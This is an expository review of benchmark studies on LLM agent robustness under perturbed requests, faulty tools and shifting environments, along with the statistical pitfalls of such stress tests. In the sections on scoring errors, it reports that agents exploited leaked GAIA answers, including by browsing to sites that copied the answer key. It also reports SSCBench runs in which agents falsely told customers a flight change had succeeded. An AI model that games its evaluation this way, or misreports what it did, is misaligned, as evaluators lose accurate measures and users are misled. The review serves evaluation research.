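Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each benchmark, first clean and then in all twelve perturbed versions. APEX-Agents contains work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon gives credit only for complete success. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Perturbed | Loss |
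|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

All ten models' scores fell on both benchmarks. The losses of 21.8% and 26.4% are relative drops in the models' average score. Averaging each model's relative loss instead gives 21.6% and 29.9%. The Toolathlon figure is higher by this method because some of the weakest models lost the largest shares of their scores there. More capable models tended to lose slightly less, but the trend could be due to chance.

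DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents but lost nearly half of it under perturbation, so a developer who chose a model by its clean score would have picked one of the most fragile.

The most harmful corruptions differed between the benchmarks, at least for the five models with a full breakdown. On APEX-Agents, corrupting the procedures did the most harm, and redundant information did more harm than missing or incorrect information, though several combinations were almost equally damaging. On Toolathlon, removing information from the request did by far the most harm. Scoring may contribute to this difference, since an agent that doesn't ask for a missing detail can still get partial credit on APEX-Agents but gets none on Toolathlon.

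Xu and colleagues also conclude that where information is corrupted matters more than how. Their evidence is that two perturbations of the same source tend to affect the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for two perturbations of the same type. The difference is small, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15.

### What a success costs

Perturbation can make an agent use more tokens even when it succeeds. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, although the median hardly changed. A few very long runs can raise the mean this much while barely affecting the median. Counting failed runs too, the model achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens.

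Successful runs cost the most when a tool's description had been rewritten to be incorrect. This edit also lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by only about five. Xu and colleagues suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and produces no error, much like a silent fault. This is plausible, but the numbers are small. Out of 19 tasks, the net loss was four with rewritten descriptions and one with each of the other two edits.

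### Did the agent notice?

Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the clean one. They graded the strongest sign of awareness in each:

| Sign of awareness | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| A passing doubt about a value or conclusion | 2 |
| A clear statement that something was wrong | 1 |
| A suspicion that an instruction, document or tool was at fault | 0 |

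The agent that clearly stated a problem gave up afterwards without asking the user or rechecking its source. In 13 of the 30 runs, the first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

The audit doesn't show how often agents notice corrupted information, because it covered only failures. An agent that noticed a problem and recovered would have passed, so its run would not be among the 30 audited. To find out whether noticing helps, someone would have to grade the successful runs too. Some perturbations also contain nothing false, such as an irrelevant story about past deliveries.

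Only ten of the 30 failures come from APEX-Agents, which is surprisingly few for a model whose score there fell from 88 to 47. Either most of the lost points were partial credit, or the audit missed some failures.

### A grid that changes during the game

In all these tests the world itself stays still unless the agent acts. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, used a game in which it doesn't. The agent moves around a square grid, collects three keys and opens a door, with a limit of about 200 steps. Four things make this hard:

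- **Partial observation.** The agent sees only a five-by-five window. Some cells stay hidden until it pays energy to reveal them, and special tiles follow undisclosed rules.
- **Changing surroundings.** Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the agent is moved to another cell.
- **Noisy signals.** The agent may see the wrong tile, or try to move and slip.
- **Changes in the agent.** At step 100, its moves become less reliable or its sensing more expensive.

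Each model played 50 games at each size:

| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini spent more of its early steps sensing and needed the fewest steps when it won. Qwen3 used up its energy trying out tiles without sensing much first.

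Some of the losses may have been unavoidable. The default grid has only two keys in the open, so the third key must come from a hidden cell or a special tile, which produces a key at most half the time. If neither of two special tiles produces a key and no hidden cell contains one, the game can't be won. Without a perfect player's score for comparison, readers can't tell how much of a 50% failure rate is due to the agent's mistakes.

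The game also provides little evidence about how agents respond to changes in their own abilities. The four stronger models' successful games lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so most of them probably ended before step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then varied several disturbances separately, but not changes in ability.

In those separate tests, some disturbances appeared to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved every ten steps, perhaps because this let it explore more of the grid. But each result comes from only five games, so one lucky win adds 20 percentage points to the win rate.

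### Disruptions in time and space

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds changes of this kind to tool-use tasks. At a particular time, place or state of the task, a trigger alters the world so that the obvious plan fails. Some of the nine kinds of disruption involve time, such as a hotel booking that expires while the agent is still planning. Others involve place, such as new customs rules that close a border route. In the rest, time and place interact, as when an outage at a central warehouse spreads to regional ones.

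The 227 tasks have four levels of difficulty. Easy tasks need at most one corrective action, medium tasks need a new plan for two or three steps, and hard tasks need a new plan for the whole job. In impossible tasks, the agent should recognise that nothing will work and tell the user.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
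| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the models tested. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 13.2%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini, so the overall score is best read alongside the scores for the four levels.

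Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes. If the road from Calais to London closes, an agent may keep trying to drive along it because it is still working from the old state of the world. It may see the error but misread the cause, for example by assuming that it mistyped the city's name. Or it may reroute through Dunkirk and stop without checking that the parcel reached London. Iannillo and colleagues also saw agents misread the cause of an error, blaming their own parameters for a permanent tool fault.

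Four models also attempted the tasks without the disruptions, and all did better, so the disruptions cause at least part of the difficulty. Faulty tasks may cause some of it too. The automatic check confirmed that each disruption defeats the original plan, but Hui and colleagues don't describe a run that confirms the intended recovery works. One design they publish requires insulin to reach a clinic before 8:00, but the clinic doesn't open until 8:00. The design also gives the clinic's new closing time as noon, while the simulated user's instructions give it as 10:00. Three people reviewed the final tasks and may have caught such errors. Three models had eight attempts at each task, and even the best solved fewer than half, which could be because the tasks were very hard or because some were broken.

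### Repairing a plan or making a new one

After a disruption, an agent can repair its plan by changing only the steps that no longer work, or it can replan from the current state. If the truck is in Calais when the road to London closes, adding a drive through Dunkirk is enough to repair the plan. The agent can check the repaired plan as a validator would.

Replanning is better when one change disrupts many later steps. Suppose the London office also closes at noon, before the truck can arrive by the longer route. The agent may now need another destination or another day, and either choice affects the unloading, the driver's return and what to tell the customer. If it patches these one at a time, it may fix the route but leave the unloading booked for the wrong time.

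An agent should also replan when it can still carry out its old plan but the plan no longer meets the goal. Hui and colleagues give the example of buying the cheapest flight when prices change halfway through. No step fails, because the agent can still buy the ticket it chose earlier, but it has to compare prices again to find the cheapest one.

The levels in STT-Arena roughly follow this distinction, and every model did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. But hard tasks are also longer, and Hui and colleagues did not compare the two strategies on the same tasks. We can tell from their scores that agents find large changes of plan difficult, but we can't tell when an agent would do better to start again.

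### Training agents with noise

Noise can also be used for training. In May 2026, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task 64 times, and training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. At most half of the attempts contain noise. An attempt with reward *r* gets the weight

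(*r* − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. Chen and colleagues calculate these separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose 80% of clean deliveries succeed and 30% of noisy ones. If the two groups were equal in size and pooled, every success would have a weight of 0.90. Calculated separately, a noisy success has a weight of 1.53 and a clean one 0.50, so the model learns more from the success that was harder to achieve.

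Training starts without noise. Whenever noise lowers the success rate by less than five percentage points, the program makes the noise harsher and more frequent. Mixing in attempts without noise was essential. On noisy food-delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% after the full training but only 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy. The untrained model scored 11.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested the models on τ²-bench and VitaBench, and on the noisy versions from AgentNoiseBench, which several of them had helped to build. These are the average success rates over six domains, compared with GSPO, the same kind of training without noise:

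| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Ordinary training improved the models' task performance but hardly changed the share of it lost to noise. Training with noise reduced that share considerably. It also improved clean scores in every domain, though only by one or two points on average.

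It is much less clear whether the gain extends to unfamiliar noise. The test tasks were new to the models and the noise came from a different generator, but most kinds of noise had also appeared in training: ambiguous, contradictory and redundant requests, and tools that failed or gave incomplete, misleading or redundant replies. Only topic drift and boundary probing were absent from training, and the main results don't report them separately.

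Hui and colleagues also trained a small model on tasks with disruptions, which raised its STT-Arena score from 10.6% to 27.2%. About 43% of that gain came from the impossible tasks, which make up 13% of the benchmark, so much of what the model learned was when to give up. The training and test tasks were generated by the same procedure and used the same nine kinds of disruption. A better test of whether such gains carry over to new kinds of disruption would be to leave one kind out of training and test the model on it.

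## Whether a stress test supports the claim made from it

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 deliveries in normal conditions and 60 when the loading tool is faulty. Before blaming the fault for the 20 lost deliveries, the tester has to rule out other explanations. That takes six conditions, any of which can fail:

| Condition | How it can fail in the delivery |
|---|---|
| The goal is unchanged | The new request mentions "our London customer", so the agent drives to the customer instead of the office |
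| A solution remains | The tester closes both roads into London |
| Only one thing changed | The runs with the faulty tool also have a shorter time limit |
| The fault reached the agent | The harness retries the failed call, and the agent never sees the error |
| The oracle is sound | The checker looks for the parcel at the office's old address |
| The fall exceeds ordinary variation | The agent would have lost a dozen deliveries on a second attempt with nothing changed |

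If the fault never reaches the agent, the agent looks more robust than it is, because the tester is scoring ordinary runs. Breaking any of the first three conditions usually makes the agent look less robust than it is. An unsound oracle can make it look more or less robust.

The automatic checks that Xu and colleagues ran on each perturbed task cover the first three conditions and a log of injected faults covers the fourth, but the last two take more work to check.

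### Two planners for one robot arm

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared a language model with a fixed script. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and put it down in a marked zone. In half the runs Llama 3 planned the moves, and in the other half the script did. Each planner made 75 runs, matched so that both faced the same starting position, the same random seed and the same fault settings:

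| Condition | Runs per planner | Script succeeded | Llama 3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Out-of-date view of the block | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Arm sent beyond its reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted plan | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Out-of-date view and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 75 | 48 | 33 |

The whole gap comes from the corrupted plans. Llama 3 writes its plan as structured text, and the fault deletes required fields or breaks the syntax. A checking program then rejects the plan, and the arm doesn't move. The script passes its plan directly to the robot without turning it into text, so the fault never affected the script.

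This is unfair as a comparison of two planners, because only one of them had the fault. If the script had also written its plan as text, the checking program would presumably have rejected that too. The comparison is more defensible if it's between two complete systems, since a system that passes plans as text has a weak point that the other lacks. Joy draws roughly this distinction and attributes the gap to the interface, not to the model's reasoning. But a rejected plan ended the run. A harness that returned the error message and asked for a new plan might have recovered many of the 15 runs, and it would have tested how the model responds to an error.

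The fault rate is also doubtful. According to Joy's formula, the fault should corrupt 46% of plans at the lowest setting, 73% at the middle one and all of them at the highest. Yet all five runs failed at every setting. If the formula were right, the chance of all ten runs failing at the two lower settings would be only about 0.4%. Either the fault corrupted plans more often than intended, or something else broke them.

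Joy set the planner's view of the block to lag by 0.56, 1.02 or 1.5 seconds, but the simulator stored only half a second of history, so all three settings produced the same half-second delay. As a result, the planner saw the block 2.5 cm from its true position, an error the gripper could tolerate. The script read the block's position directly from the simulator, so it may have bypassed this fault too.

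When the fault sent the arm beyond its reach, neither planner could succeed, because each generated its plan once and received no feedback on where the arm went. In the slipping-grip runs, the shared seeds determined when the block slipped, and both planners lost it in the same runs.

Joy goes too far in concluding from the 60 runs without corrupted plans that Llama 3 showed "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under physical disturbances. Any planner that could write six correct steps for one block would have got the same results, because nothing it did afterwards could affect them. The script is still useful as a baseline, because without it a reader might have blamed Llama 3 for dropped blocks that no planner could have held on to.

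Even the perfect match between the planners depends on the scoring rule. Joy sets the radius of the target zone at 5 cm, with an outer limit of 8 cm, but lists it as 18 cm among the safety monitor's settings. At the mildest setting of the out-of-reach fault, the script left the block 17.9 cm from the centre and Llama 3 left it 18.4 cm away. With an 18 cm radius, the script would have passed all five of those runs and Llama 3 none.

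### Intervals and paired tests

A small test leaves a wide range of possible success rates. On the clean Toolathlon tasks used by Xu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3 each scored 32.0, or 8 successes in 25 tasks. (GPT-5.6-Sol's 34.0 would be eight and a half tasks, so that figure must have a different basis.) The Wilson interval, which Joy also uses, gives a 95% range for a success rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* tasks, with *z* = 1.96, it is

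( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.32 and *n* = 25, this comes to 0.344 ± 0.172, or about 17% to 52%. An agent with a true success rate of either 20% or 50% on such tasks could plausibly have scored 8 out of 25.

The interval assumes that the 25 tasks are a random sample of the tasks we care about, which isn't quite true. Toolathlon has 79 tasks, and Xu and colleagues used the 25 for which the clean run and all twelve perturbed versions finished within their computing budget. This selection may have favoured short tasks, which give agents fewer chances to go wrong.

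Much of the interval's width comes from not knowing whether the sample contains easy or hard tasks. A stress test can avoid this problem by running the same tasks with and without the perturbation, so that a hard task counts equally against both scores. This is a paired design. To use it, the tester has to look at what happened to each task instead of comparing two totals. Here are two agents that both complete 15 of 25 deliveries in normal conditions and 8 of 25 with a faulty tool:

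| Result for a task | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded both times | 8 | 3 |
| Succeeded only without the fault | 7 | 12 |
| Succeeded only with the fault | 0 | 5 |
| Failed both times | 10 | 5 |

Both agents have the same separate intervals, 41% to 77% without the fault and 17% to 52% with it. Because the two intervals overlap, a cautious reader might conclude that the fault had no clear effect on either agent.

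McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the fault made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The first agent had seven losses and no gains. Seven tosses land the same way only 1.6% of the time, so the fault probably did some harm. The second agent had 12 losses and 5 gains, and a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 14% of the time. Its results vary so much from run to run that the same net loss of seven deliveries could well be chance.

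With more changes, an approximation is convenient. If *b* tasks changed one way and *c* the other, the tester calculates

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a value that large. In Joy's experiment the script won 15 of the matched pairs that Llama 3 lost, and Llama 3 won none that the script lost. This gives 14²/15 = 13.07, which chance would produce about three times in 10,000. The separate intervals, 53% to 74% for the script and 33% to 55% for Llama 3, overlap slightly, so the paired test is clearly more sensitive here.

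It doesn't make the comparison fairer, though. All 15 pairs come from a fault that could affect only Llama 3, and no significance test can detect that. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and Joy's often weren't. The block's position, the physics and the model's choice of words were all fixed, so when the fault sent the arm out of reach, a planner's five runs at each setting all left the block at exactly the same distance from the target. Those five runs are closer to a single run than to five independent ones.

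### How much a score moves by itself

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' results vary when nothing changes between runs. The study combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation.

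One pair of runs at temperature zero shows how the same request can produce different results. Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Its reasoning was the same in both runs for the first 93 tokens. It then wrote that it would "search for" the class in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the second it searched the whole directory, looked more closely at the code and succeeded. If a tester had reworded the request between the runs, the rewording would have looked like the cause of the different results.

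Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical in their data, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

Scores vary more between runs on smaller benchmarks. If the tasks were similar, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 6.7 points on 25. By this rough standard, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall of 7.9 points on Toolathlon is not much larger than we would expect from rerunning the test. However, all ten models' scores fell, which would happen only about once in a thousand tests if the perturbations had no effect. Xu and colleagues therefore have good evidence that their perturbations lower scores, but much weaker evidence about which models they affect most.

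Ordinary variation between runs also affects which failures people study. Xu and colleagues chose the 30 failures they audited because the model had succeeded on the clean version of the same task. A repeat attempt can fail without any perturbation, so the altered information may not have caused some of the 30. Running each clean task several more times would give a rough estimate of how many.

A paired test accounts for chance on each task but not for something that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test that correctly described two observed runs but couldn't establish that the methods behind them differed. It recommends repeating the entire run before claiming a difference between two systems.

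### Evidence that arrives too late

Even when a fault clearly caused a failure, there can be more than one explanation for why the agent fell for it. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The tester blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. In *SSCBench*, two runs with this fault go as follows:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool reports success | The tool reports success |
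| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent looks up the reservation and gets the old flight |
| 3 | The agent looks up the reservation and gets the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

Both agents gave the customer the same false information, and both saw the unchanged reservation at some point. Only the agent in run B had the contrary evidence when it spoke. To claim that an agent trusted a false result despite contrary evidence, a tester has to show that

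*T*_E < *T*_S

where *T*_E is the step at which the evidence is complete and *T*_S is the step at which the agent first uses the affected information.

Finding *T*_E takes some care because the evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same reservation or item, and be untouched by the tester. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to contradict the false result. For example, if a shop's tool returns the wrong colour for an ordered shirt, a list of all the colours on sale is enough only if the agent also knows which entry belongs to that order.

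The SSCBench researchers built 120 cases from τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, 30 for each of four faults. They accepted a case only if an agent could have obtained the evidence in time through its normal tools. Five models took part. In the main analysis of the blocked flight change, with one run per model and case, the numbers narrow quickly:

| Runs | Number |
|---|---|
| Agent used the information about the change | 141 |
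| It relied on the false report of success | 101 |
| It relied on the report, and contrary evidence appeared at some point | 44 |
| It relied on the report, and the evidence came before first use | 17 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. That is a fair measure of how often the report spread, but it would greatly exaggerate how often agents ignored evidence against it. In 84 of those 101 runs, the agent did not have the evidence in time, because it came too late in 27 and never came in 57. The published figures imply that the evidence arrived in time in the remaining 57 of the 141 runs, and that agents rejected the report in 40 of them and relied on it in 17, or 30%.

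The models also failed for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs and never saw the unchanged reservation. GPT-5.6-Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. The smaller DeepSeek Flash model accounts for 13 or 14 of the 17 runs in which an agent went ahead despite having the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore needs to look up the reservation after each change, while DeepSeek Flash needs to act more on the evidence it finds.

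Whether agents read the reservation back depended partly on the interface. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged this check, the number of runs in which agents did it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115 matched runs, and no agent got the evidence in time. Agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76 with the cue. In 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs, the timing of the evidence also differed between attempts by the same agent on the same case.

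For two of the other faults, the same reply contained both the false information and the evidence against it, so agents had both at once. One fault moved the return date of a round trip to an earlier date that conflicted with the outbound flight, and agents relied on the wrong date in all 149 runs. The other changed the payment type, which then conflicted with the payment's identifier, and misled agents in 89 of 150 runs. These results are much better evidence that agents overlook contradictions than the result for the blocked flight change.

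At the end of the run, the agent no longer endorsed the false report in 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, but still endorsed it in 14 of the 17 where the evidence came in time. Scoring only the final message would therefore make the late group look good, even though those agents had already given the customer false information and may not have undone its effects.

### When the scoring is wrong

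The same study tested whether a program could find these events automatically. Three people independently labelled 120 runs with faults, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared the labels with several automatic methods, including an adapted version of AgentRx, the diagnosis system by Barke and colleagues:

| Method | Runs misled by the fault that it found | Other faulted runs it wrongly flagged | Exact step of first reliance found |
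|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model with the trajectory, tool descriptions and policy | 56% | 15 of 22 | 34% |
| The same, with a description of the fault and its counterevidence | 83% | 16 of 20 | 49% |
| Adapted AgentRx | 82% | 16 of 30 | 51% |

The second judge wrongly flagged 5 of the 32 runs without a fault, but 16 of the 20 in which the agent met a fault and did not rely on it. It seems to have detected that something was wrong in the run and counted it as the agent's mistake.

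The errors were also uneven. AgentRx detected 93% of the misled agents when the evidence had arrived in time, but only 9% when the evidence had never appeared. A tester who relied on it would conclude that agents that never check are rarely misled, although all of them were misled in the flight-change runs.

Uneven errors can even create a fall in score where there was none. Suppose an agent's true success rate is *p*, and a judge accepts a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures. The measured success rate is then

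*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs with or without a perturbation. If the judge accepts 95% of clean successes and 10% of failures, the clean score is 69.5%. Perturbed runs may be longer and messier, and if the judge accepts only 80% of the successes there, the score falls to 59% even though the agent succeeds just as often. People can estimate the judge's acceptance rates for successes and failures by checking a sample of runs from both conditions.

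Programs that compare answers with a key can be wrong too, and so can the harness around them. Princeton University's reliability tracker team found three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA's questions or learn where to look for them. The correct answer was in a file in a folder the agent could open, the paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents that had to search the web went straight to a site with a copy of the questions and answers.

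Leaked answers raise an agent's ordinary score, but their effect on a stress test is harder to predict. An agent that has the answer doesn't need its other tools, so it will look robust when they fail. But if it finds the answer by searching for the question's exact words, the search may miss it when the question is reworded, and the tester will record a sensitivity to wording.

The team also found that the agent had been failing every task with an Excel spreadsheet because the harness lacked a software component. Such tasks, like those with a wrong answer key, lower an agent's accuracy but raise its outcome consistency, and perturbation can't lower its score on them any further. Errors in the answer key distort other measures too. When the team left out the τ-bench tasks with grading errors, nearly all agents scored better on predictability and safety. An agent that is confident in a correct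 answer is scored as overconfident if the key is wrong.

The Princeton team closed the three leaks and repaired the harness for the final version of their study. Scores from before and after the repair come from different systems, even where the model is the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, and that developers should retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. There is good reason to take that literally, since removing the cue in SSCBench alone raised the share of misled agents from 66% to 100%.

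## Whether more capable models withstand more

Recovering from a broken tool is itself a planning problem, because the agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it means and find another way to the goal. A better planner should do this better, just as a model that understands a request shouldn't depend on its exact wording. One can therefore argue that robustness follows from general capability and needs no separate work. This must be true in the limit, because perturbations would not lower the success rate of an agent that completed every task under every condition.

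On the opposite view, more capable agents may not withstand more, because developers mostly train and test them with tools that work. An agent that accepts every reply is then nearly always right, and it finishes sooner than one that checks. More of this training could make it better at its tasks without making it any more likely to question a bad reply. Zhu and colleagues think recovery may be a distinct ability that needs its own training. Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument from perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, since researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. As long as agents fail, two with the same accuracy can differ in how much worse they do after a small change.

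The training experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this second view, since ordinary training raised their models' scores without much reducing the share lost to noise. But the models were small and trained on a narrow range of tasks, and gains between generations of large models may work differently.

### A ratio from six models

Zhu and colleagues report that fault tolerance in ToolMaze improves 3.66 times more slowly with model scale than ordinary task success. They took the six models in their test with published parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and plotted two scores for each against its total number of parameters. One score was the success rate without faults, and the other was the recovery rate. To each they fitted a line of the form

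score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of parameters)

so *b* is the number of percentage points that go with a tenfold increase in parameters. It came to 17.85 for success without faults and 4.88 for recovery, and 17.85/4.88 = 3.66. Going by these lines, a model ten times larger than another would complete about 18 more tasks in a hundred, but recover from only about five more faults in a hundred.

The six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has about eleven times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the line predicts that its success rate will be nearly 19 points higher. Without faults, the larger model succeeded 42.0% of the time and the smaller one 41.5%. Most of the slope must therefore come from differences between developers, whose larger models may also have had better training.

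The recovery rate also averages over four kinds of fault, and models of every size rarely recovered from the silent ones. Those near-zero scores limit how much the average can rise. The ratio may mostly reflect this, and if so, it doesn't show that recovery from an ordinary error message improves almost four times more slowly than task success.

### Two sizes of one model

To avoid comparing models from different developers, Iannillo and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b against gpt-oss-120b. They divided each run's score with faults by its score without them. They estimated that this ratio was 0.009 lower for the larger model, with a 95% interval from 0.39 lower to 0.37 higher. They conclude that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance" for these two models, but acknowledge that an interval this wide is also consistent with a considerable advantage for either model.

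The larger model was also hardly any better when the tools worked. It scored 8.37 out of 10 in one control condition and 8.11 in the other, while the smaller model scored 8.13 and 8.30. Because the two models were similarly capable on these tasks, the experiment can't show what effect a real difference in capability would have. Most of the faults it introduced disabled every tool, which left little for a better planner to do.

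Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller model finished 95.6%. About half of that gap was also present without faults, and the rest could be due to chance. Nearly all the unfinished runs had hit a time limit.

### Two years of releases

The Princeton study measures progress by release date. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

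Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and only robustness concerns perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues list robustness on GAIA as an exception to the slow trend. Consistency is one of the measures slowing the average's rise. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways and varies between them.

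The tracker's published scores allow a more direct comparison. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the agents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has these rank correlations with the other scores:

| Score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.9 |
| Predictability | 0.9 |
| Robustness, all three kinds of change | 0.5 |
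| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.2 |

More accurate agents are clearly more reliable overall, but most of that relationship comes from predictability, which the tracker measures with the Brier score. That score partly depends on accuracy by definition. An agent that is fully confident in every answer gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score would rise as it became more accurate, even though its confidence still wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

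When requests are reworded, an agent's accuracy is barely related to how much of that accuracy it keeps. The agent that kept the largest share, 96%, was right only half the time on the original requests. The most accurate agent kept 90%, the same as one with an accuracy of 28%. For tool faults and altered interfaces, most scores are too close to the maximum to show whether more capable models withstand them better.

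### Ten models and an index

Xu and colleagues measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks, and robustness by the share of the clean score lost. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak, with the published scores giving a rank correlation of about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues shuffled the index scores among the models 100,000 times to see how often chance would produce a correlation at least as strong, and neither result was significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship.

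The three most capable models tested, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, lost less than half as much as the others on average, 8% against 27% on APEX-Agents and 17% against 35% on Toolathlon. The size of this gap depends heavily on which models are included in the leading group. Qwen3.8-Max, next on the index and only two points behind Kimi-K3, lost over 40% on both benchmarks. Including it in the leading group changes the averages to 17% against 25% on APEX-Agents and 23% against 34% on Toolathlon.

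Xu and colleagues also found that a model's robustness on one benchmark barely predicted its robustness on the other, with a rank correlation of only about 0.05. They suggest that robustness may depend mostly on the setting, but 25 tasks with one run each may also be too few to measure it. If so, noise would make the measured correlation between robustness and capability weak even if the true relationship were strong.

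### The same agents in three orders

These four results are easy to quote together as one finding, but the researchers were comparing different things:

| Study | A more capable model has | A more robust model has |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | More parameters, across developers | A higher recovery rate |
| Iannillo and colleagues | More parameters, within one family | A larger share of its normal score under faults |
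| Rabanser and colleagues | A later release date | A higher average of consistency, predictability and robustness |
| Xu and colleagues | A higher index score | A smaller relative degradation |

A model with many more parameters can be no better at the task, as with both gpt-oss and Qwen3.5. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, training data and reasoning at once. The index comes closest to what most people mean by capability, but Xu and colleagues used each model family's highest published score, which may come from a higher reasoning setting than the one they tested.

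How we measure robustness matters just as much. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 deliveries with working tools and another 100 in which the loading tool fails once. As in ToolMaze, an agent can recover from the fault and still fail to complete the delivery.

| Agent | Delivered, no fault | Delivered, with fault | Points lost | Share lost | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 76% |
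| B | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% | 85% |
| C | 30 | 21 | 9 | 30% | 60% |

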